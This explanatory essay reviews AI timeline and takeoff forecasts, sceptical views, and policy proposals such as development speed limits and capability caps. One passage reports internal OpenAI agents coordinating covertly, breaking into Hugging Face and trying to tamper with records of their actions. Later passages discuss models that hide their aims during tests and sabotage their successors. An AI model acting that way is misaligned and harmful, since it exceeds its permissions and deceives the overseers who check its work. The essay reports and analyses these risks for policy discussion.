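In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that much larger training runs might give AI a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. That jump did not happen, although horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically.

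In April 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes that nobody had found. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's date.

The forecasters disagree mostly about how late the milestones might be. According to Lifland and colleagues, in August Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Brendan Halstead's first published forecast had a median of January 2029.

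The delay of a few years in 2025 was small compared with the decades by which Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously shortened their timelines. Statements collected by the AI Futures Project imply that Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, then stayed at 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

### The retreat that newspapers reported

While the team was writing AI 2027, lead author Kokotajlo's median for the events it describes moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept the story in 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it "would be annoying". The post suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were later.

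The note didn't prevent confusion when the group published its new model at the end of the year. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had pushed back his forecast for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc ran one saying that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, as the AI Futures Project pointed out in its January 2026 clarification. That comparison would have made his forecast look later even if he hadn't changed his mind.

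The newspapers also got the timing wrong. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025, four months before the new model came out, and the model added at most about a year. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It also made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website instead of Lifland's.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later by about three years, and Lifland moved his by about four. But in their next three updates they still forecast short timelines, contrary to what readers might have concluded from the headlines.

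### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues announced on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. METR had estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as its historical pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace 1.7-fold.

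Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that high in November. To compare that pace with AI 2027, the team reproduced the scenario's general trend in their current model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the simulated scenario did not reach 1.7 until around April 2027, five months behind reality.

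The story itself implies a shorter lead. In it, algorithms improve at three times the normal rate by January 2027. If algorithms provide half of all progress, AI as a whole is then improving at twice the normal rate, so it must have passed 1.7 times the normal rate before January, which would make the lead less than two months. The difference probably comes from the time needed to train new models, which the current AI Futures Model includes.

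The team then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on whether the method allows for uncertain inputs |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
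| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on when AI's help began |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

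The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If its recent progress was unusual or METR misjudged it, several of the dates would be wrong together. The earliest date has the weakest support. It comes from keeping only the runs that match the observed value of 1.7. When an observation is very improbable under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that 1.7 is correct, then bases the forecast on the small fraction of runs with the most extreme inputs. When the team also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

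Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They couldn't determine why their model had been so far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their progress.

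### Behind on most measures, ahead on one

AI progress can be behind the scenario overall and still be catching up. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, AI would have fallen about two to five months behind in the 16 months from publication to August 2026. If it is now improving at the rate the scenario predicts for April 2027, it would be closing that gap.

That doesn't explain why AI's contribution to research went from the measure furthest behind to the one furthest ahead. If both the May and November figures are right, the extra pace due to AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three months. AI's help may have grown that fast, since coding agents improved a great deal in 2026. Otherwise, the authors' spring estimate was too low or METR's 80% is too high. If Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from extra experiments, AI's share would fall to 44% and the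 AI-driven pace to 1.4. The story reaches that pace during 2026, so Anthropic would have no lead over it.

Data from other companies also look much less like the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI and Google figures on the length of real internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. The horizons implied by AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as those at either company, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than in the scenario. Critics replied that Anthropic might be well ahead of both and that some of the tasks might be impossible for anyone. Neither reply seems likely to explain a hundredfold gap. But the gap doesn't refute METR's result, because AI that fails at most long projects can still speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who supervise it.

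### What would count against the new forecast

The February 2027 date depends on a median run in which AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and researchers can test that claim now. Claude Opus 5's preliminary results on questions with checkable answers support it, but the rejected papers and copied methods in open-ended tests are evidence against it. If broader tests showed that current models choose experiments worse than an ordinary researcher at a leading company, the February date would lose its basis.

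Anthropic's scores on the index that METR used offer another test. They rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网. If AI's contribution kept growing as it apparently did between May and November, progress by May 2027 would be about 3.5 times as fast as the old rate, or more than 50 points a year. A rate still near 29 would suggest weaker feedback than the filtered model implies, but wouldn't contradict the extrapolation to mid-2027 that assumes no further acceleration. A fall toward 15 would undermine both. METR would need harder tests to tell these cases apart.

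A Superhuman AI Researcher was forecast as more likely than not by the end of 2027, so that forecast will have been wrong if none exists by then. The forecast for TED-AI is much harder to fault, because odds between 35% and 65% are compatible with either outcome. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* warned that even by the end of that year it would probably be difficult to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

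## The opposing view: gradual progress and slow spread

In the forecasts revised in November 2026, AI automates its own research in 2027 and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Many critics agree that AI will become extremely capable but reject this order of events. Some think AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption takes decades. Others think AI can't take over research until it can do most other work as well.

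### Invention, innovation and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is when people and businesses decide to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so AI could improve quickly and still take decades to transform the economy. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects.

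The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an AI that books travel, which has to fail in the real world before it can learn from its failures. Its developer must wait for data on those failures, and few customers want to be test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two extremes, the chess program AlphaZero and Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of practice against itself. When the comparison appeared, Waymo's cars had been in development for about 20 years and still didn't carry passengers on freeways or in snow.

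Low reliability is one reason for slow adoption. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks can give the same 70% score to two very different agents. One solves the same 70% of tasks every time, so a business can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing any task, so someone has to check all its work.

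Narayanan also estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would be only 1.5 times as fast. Estimates of labour uplift at Anthropic are already higher, ranging from about 2 to 10 times. AI must be helping the company's researchers with more than code, or they have reorganised their work to benefit more from AI-written code. Either way, the 1.5 figure for ordinary software engineering is a poor guide to AI research.

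### Why slow adoption doesn't rule out a fast takeoff

A company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or other industries. A takeoff inside one company could therefore last months even if adoption elsewhere takes decades, provided the company can still pay for its chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a guide published later in 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that self-improving AI isn't central to their disagreement with AI 2027. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan separates four achievements that people often treat as one, though none guarantees any of the others: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence.

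Even a superintelligence could not do some things quickly, or at all. A cure for cancer would need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients, however clever the drug's designer is. Predicting the weather a year ahead is impossible because the weather is chaotic. These limits don't mean that a superintelligence couldn't exist. An AI could be far better than any human at AI research even if a drug it designed in an afternoon took ten years to test.

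Narayanan's argument about research is a stronger challenge to fast takeoff. He distinguishes two kinds of "self-improvement". In the first, a model suggests thousands of small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (a hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training). In the second, AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it. Narayanan expects the first kind to make models faster and cheaper, because a program can measure speed and cost. He thinks creativity is much further off because nobody knows how to score it.

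This is close to Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability. A loop that improves only efficiency can't keep accelerating. In his talk, Narayanan described a then-unfinished study by Kirgis and colleagues, and the rejected papers in that study fit his view.

The 2025 guide said that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. By July 2026, Narayanan thought it could be achieved in a laboratory. His expectations for the economy didn't change, because they had never depended on self-improvement being distant. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study the question, among others, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of social change more than AI's capabilities do.

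It is hard to say what would prove this view wrong. The guide warns readers not to abandon it because of a breakthrough, or adopt it because of a disappointing model, since the view concerns what happens after a model exists. Its economic claims would be in doubt if a large, heavily regulated profession such as medicine handed most of its work to AI within two or three years, as would its claim about research if agents began producing open-ended work that experts accepted.

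Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting comparison includes teams that use simple software. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for winning forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from training and tools more than from biology, and that AI is one of the tools. Their answer makes the forecasting prediction harder to test, because the human side improves whenever the AI does. A fair test would need to specify in advance which tools the human team could use.

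### Erdil's case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously worked at Epoch AI, disputes the takeoff itself. He and his colleagues have argued that research requires a wide range of ordinary abilities as well as technical skill, plus physical inputs such as chips and equipment. In their view, an AI with all the abilities of a good researcher could also do most office jobs. Broad automation would therefore come before or alongside automated research, so no company would have millions of automated researchers while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

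This argument depends on which abilities are hard for AI, a question Erdil debated with Matthew Barnett on Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed about whether agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world, is much harder for AI than expert skill in one field. Erdil thought it was, and expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to raise economic growth substantially, while Barnett expected 10 to 15 years.

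In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years. Patel summarised this as about 20% for an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

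Erdil doesn't deny that a feedback loop exists, but he doubts that AI working with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could improve by many orders of magnitude before the loop faded. The limits on compute for experiments are one reason to share that doubt.

Kokotajlo replied that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once research sped up. That answers Erdil only if AI can automate research while it still has those weaknesses. If AI must learn as efficiently as a person before it can do research well, the speedup would come too late to give it that ability.

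AI's progress in mathematics supports Kokotajlo, because it shows that AI can reach expert level in one field while failing at much easier jobs. Open-ended research tests support Erdil, because they suggest that AI lacks general skills, such as noticing that an approach has failed, admitting where an idea came from and recognising which result matters. Better training on AI research alone might not teach these skills.

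The two forecasts are closer than they look. A 20% chance is odds of one to four, so Erdil would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. If the starting chance were 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. One example of such evidence would be progress that kept speeding up for a year at a company whose experiment compute had barely grown. Another would be AI that ran a company's research without human help but still couldn't do ordinary office work, since Erdil expects the two abilities to arrive together.

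Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will do simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. These predictions would test whether AI is becoming as general as he expects, but they wouldn't settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year. If neither happens by then, both men will have been too optimistic about AI.

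Erdil, the best-known sceptic of fast takeoff, now expects full automation much sooner than his earlier dates implied. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, or around 2055. His median for full automation is now 2040, roughly 15 years earlier, though the two milestones may not be exactly the same. Many forecasters before language models expected full automation later than that.

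### The appeal of a detailed story

A different objection to AI 2027 is that it is a story, and detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher odds, even though two events together are never more likely than one of them alone. The extra detail supplied a cause and made the outcome easier to imagine.

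AI 2027 is very detailed, and readers may come away more confident than its separate steps justify. A fast takeoff depends on automated coding, automated research judgement, high returns to research and enough computing power. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 24%.

But the four conditions probably aren't independent. A general advance in how models learn would help with both coding and judgement, and better judgement would get more out of the same computing power. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance of all four holding would be 70%. The true figure depends on how closely they are linked, which nobody has measured.

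The objection is also much stronger against the story than against the forecast. AI research can accelerate without Chinese spies stealing a model in February 2027 or a committee voting 6–4. Many different stories end in a fast takeoff, and the chance of a fast takeoff is the sum of their probabilities.

AI 2027 accepts in its introduction that nobody can predict events like these in detail, and compares the exercise to the American military's simulations of a war over Taiwan. Working through a complete sequence can reveal connections that separate forecasts miss, and specific claims let people check later who was right. The supplements also give ranges of dates rather than the story's single path. This is a good defence of writing a scenario, but it does less to answer the worry about how people read one, since newspapers treated the year in the title as a firm prediction. The story may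 also have influenced its own authors, who wrote most of it before they finished the takeoff forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by refusing to write scenarios. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025. They think requests for a detailed picture of 2035 make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. However, critics have less to check in their forecast because it lacks details.

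Counting the ways acceleration could happen can make it look too likely, just as counting the steps a fast takeoff requires can make it look too unlikely. Forethought puts the chance of sustaining acceleration at 50% for the software feedback loop, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. If these chances were independent, there would be only a 3.5% chance that none of the loops would sustain acceleration. But they aren't independent, and neither are the four conditions.

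Researchers could measure the effect of the story by giving one group the whole AI 2027 scenario and another only its main claims, then asking both for the probability of a fast takeoff. If the two groups gave similar answers, the scenario's vividness would matter much less than this objection implies.

### What a wider panel expects

People who write about AI takeoff are an unusual group, so a broader panel is a useful comparison. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

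Both medians are conditional on AI reaching this level this century, so including the chance that it doesn't would make them later. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's April medians for TED-AI were roughly 14 to 21 years earlier. The panel's milestone sets a lower bar in each occupation but includes every occupation, so it isn't clear which of the two milestones should come first.

The word "every" could account for part of the difference. A forecaster might expect AI to surpass strong professionals in 95% of occupations by 2035 and still answer 2050 because the last few occupations would take longer. The choice of question can change the answer a lot. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answers for two similar milestones were 69 years apart. The panel's dates are evidence that broad automation will be slow, but they provide little evidence about when one company could automate its own research.

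The panel also answered before the wave of AI results in mathematics later that year and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the panelists saw that evidence and still gave dates near 2050, the gap would reflect a real disagreement about what the evidence means. If they moved their dates by a decade or more, their spring medians would look out of date. AI that outperformed strong professionals in most non-physical occupations by 2030 would count heavily against those medians.

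### Changes of mind in November 2026

Patel (2025), who has since changed his view, described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for training exercises that taught models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would soon be pointless if AI that learned on the job like a person were close.

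Less than a year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He still thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but he has changed his view of how much AI must be able to do before it can automate AI research.

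AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Ord had pointed out that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had made this progress without those abilities. He thinks they matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject while AI companies mostly want methods that work. Trying thousands of plausible ideas would therefore be more valuable in AI than in mathematics.

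He also argues that many discoveries require only that someone connect existing ideas. AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. This is plausible, but the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight, when nobody has to test all the wrong ones.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on testing. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, so a model can discard thousands of failed attempts, but an AI research idea may need days on many chips before anyone knows whether it works. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can find ideas, but not that a company would have enough chips to test them at the same rate.

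Another objection, from a reader named Cindy Wu, is that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a score that models can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study of language-model training from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other subjects.

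That is a good answer for early training, but the study used public datasets. It doesn't cover the exercises that companies buy to teach particular jobs, which were the basis of Patel's doubts in 2025. If doctors, lawyers and accountants still have to design those exercises, AI could take over much of AI research and still depend on people to broaden its abilities.

Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times faster. That is less than the tenfold acceleration in *Situational Awareness*, but far more than the 1.9-fold that METR estimated for Anthropic.

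Paul Christiano's forecast may be more surprising, since he had argued for slower takeoff in his dispute with Yudkowsky. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. By then the defence press was also reporting the change in mood. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

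These changes of mind are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. Many followed the same METR report and the same results in mathematics, so they aren't independent. People who change their minds also attract more attention than people who don't, and Mowshowitz found many sceptics among those who responded to the report.

Patel's prediction is easier to test than most. Epoch AI could repeat its InnovationEval experiment with a training method that people have just invented and no model has seen. If AI kept solving famous mathematical problems through 2028 but still couldn't match such a method, its success in mathematics would have been a poor guide to its ability in AI research.

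## What the pairing implies for strategy and policy

With short timelines and fast takeoff, legislators would have only a few years to prepare for systems that nobody has seen, and once takeoff began, the systems would change faster than anyone could pass laws. If AI arrived soon but improved gradually, governments could instead respond to each new model after seeing what it did. If takeoff were fast but decades away, they would have time to prepare.

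### How many policy cycles fit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances very fast, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The table shows how many times some ordinary procedures could run during takeoffs of three lengths: AI 2027's median of 13 months, Lifland's later median of two years, and the five years that the AI Futures Model calculated from his inputs. The first two procedures come from rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes.

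| Procedure | Length of one cycle | Cycles in 13 months | In 2 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports a serious security incident | 15 days | 26 | 48 | 121 |
| Company publishes a risk report | 6 months | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| US federal budget | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| One US Congress | 2 years | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

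Suppose a company publishes a risk report on 1 July 2027, takeoff begins the same day, and each step takes the median time forecast in AI 2027, for a total of about ten months. By the next report, on 1 January, the company's AI has done work that would have taken its human staff about seven years. Legislators who start drafting a bill that day have about four months to pass it before superintelligence arrives. In a five-year takeoff, they could pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

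### Out of sight, and ahead

Governments might also not know that takeoff had begun. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their best systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research or don't specify what to report. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered an incident in the summer of 2026 involving roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents. The agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

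A fast takeoff also makes small leads valuable, which is why even a two-month pause is such a serious setback in AI 2027. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack or threaten to attack first.

Defences may not speed up as much as threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

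### Reporting, waiting, capping and pausing

Chan and colleagues want governments to see what is happening inside the companies, to be able to slow it down, and to prepare for the consequences. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as nuclear inspectors do at American power plants. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period and develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They would also write emergency plans and fund medical defences in advance, because they couldn't develop these during a takeoff. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours.

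Amodei wants legislation to slow frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the wait could get longer (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

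A compulsory wait would create the minimum time between rounds that Ord considers so important. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four successive generations of models doing research each year. The voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly constrain even a very fast takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly short. If takeoff needed six more generations of Claude, as Häggström optimistically supposes, the voluntary waits would total only 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because older models could keep doing research during each wait and could improve the software around a model without training a new one.

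In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people, instead of how quickly AI advances. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

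A cap needs a measure that all companies accept. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to compute, but reasoning models get much of their ability from training that comes after they have learned to predict text. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without improving its perplexity, and so stay within the cap.

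The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement like the one between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland and colleagues conclude that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They argue that companies aren't on track to align one, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal its training method, and perhaps the model itself.

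### Anthropic's threshold

Most of these proposals require someone to decide when AI research has sped up dangerously. Anthropic wrote a test for this into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it sees "dramatically accelerated progress", meaning that it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year.

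The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. METR had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking this kind of danger, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it.

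In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model probably hadn't met it. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected pace.

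METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Cotra read METR's separate estimate that progress had roughly doubled by October and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Part of this disagreement is about dates, since Anthropic could have been below the threshold in July and above it in October.

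METR's October estimate doesn't settle the matter either. METR compared recent progress with the average earlier pace, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, which is a harder test. METR's doubt about how much of the acceleration came from AI matters less, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. The strongest argument that Anthropic has met the threshold is its own forecast, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it removed its forecasts from METR's public report.

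Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it meets the threshold, but it has committed to work toward an "eyes on everything" system that would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The company also plans deeper alignment assessments and more security research. In its policy, it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

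### Safety research by AI

AI that speeds up capabilities research might also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. If they can do the same on many others, a company could use millions of automated safety researchers during takeoff, and there would be less need to slow down.

Success may depend on the kind of problem, though. Agents can try thousands of remedies for a fault when a test shows whether each one worked. The most dangerous fault would be a model that hides its aims and behaves well whenever people test it, and nobody can reliably measure that. Researchers would also be relying on AI that might itself be misaligned. Chan and colleagues say that reliably using AI to oversee AI is an unsolved problem, and warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successors.

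People can check the results of automated safety research, but their checking then limits its speed. In AI 2027, Agent-4 improves algorithms 50 times as fast as before. If human checking held safety research to 20 times its old speed, safety would fall behind each month by another two and a half years of work at the old pace. Automated safety research could keep up early in a takeoff, when the speed-ups are small. Later, it could keep up only if people trusted AI to check the results.

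### Racing or slowing down

*Situational Awareness* starts from premises much like the AI Futures Project's but recommends nearly the opposite policy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to build it before China does. He wants companies to guard their models and methods against spies, and expects the government to take charge of the project before it is finished. He acknowledges the danger of losing control, but argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to use for safety, such as a few extra months to work on alignment during takeoff.

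Fast takeoff weakens the argument that a lead gives the leader time for caution. A three-month lead may equal years of progress at the ordinary rate, but it still allows a pause of only three months. Whether that is enough depends on how much safety research can speed up, so Aschenbrenner's plan needs automated safety research to work well. It also needs good security. If China can steal the training method, as Lifland and colleagues expect, American progress would speed up China's too, and the United States would lose the lead it needed for a pause.

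The slowdown plan has a different weakness, since it needs other countries to comply. Governments can count data centres, but a software-driven explosion needs no new chips, so inspectors would have to know what existing chips were doing. Chan and colleagues want more research on how to verify such agreements, which suggests that the methods aren't ready. Someone who accepts the forecast of short timelines and fast takeoff has reason to agree with Aschenbrenner if they think verification is hopeless but alignment is manageable, and to support a pause if they believe the opposite.

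Amodei takes a position in between. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chip export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow some caution.

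### Whether the forecasts feed the race

A company that believes a small lead will become decisive has a strong reason to hurry, and so does every rival that hears the same forecast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's investor filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that fails. On his reading, Anthropic won't slow down much unless the others do too.

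Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to copy both its safety practices and its speed, and that this does more harm than good if the practices aren't good enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's September essay on the ground that the leading company shouldn't help decide how fast the whole field moves. Amodei's later proposals partly answer this objection. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

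It is hard to know how much scenarios such as AI 2027 intensify the race. AI companies would want to automate their most expensive work even if nobody had predicted an intelligence explosion. The same predictions have led people to call for a slowdown, including Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies. The idea most likely to intensify the race is that whoever gets there first wins. Readers who take only that idea from AI 2027 overlook its first ending, in which the American company stays ahead and almost everyone dies.

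### If the forecasts are wrong

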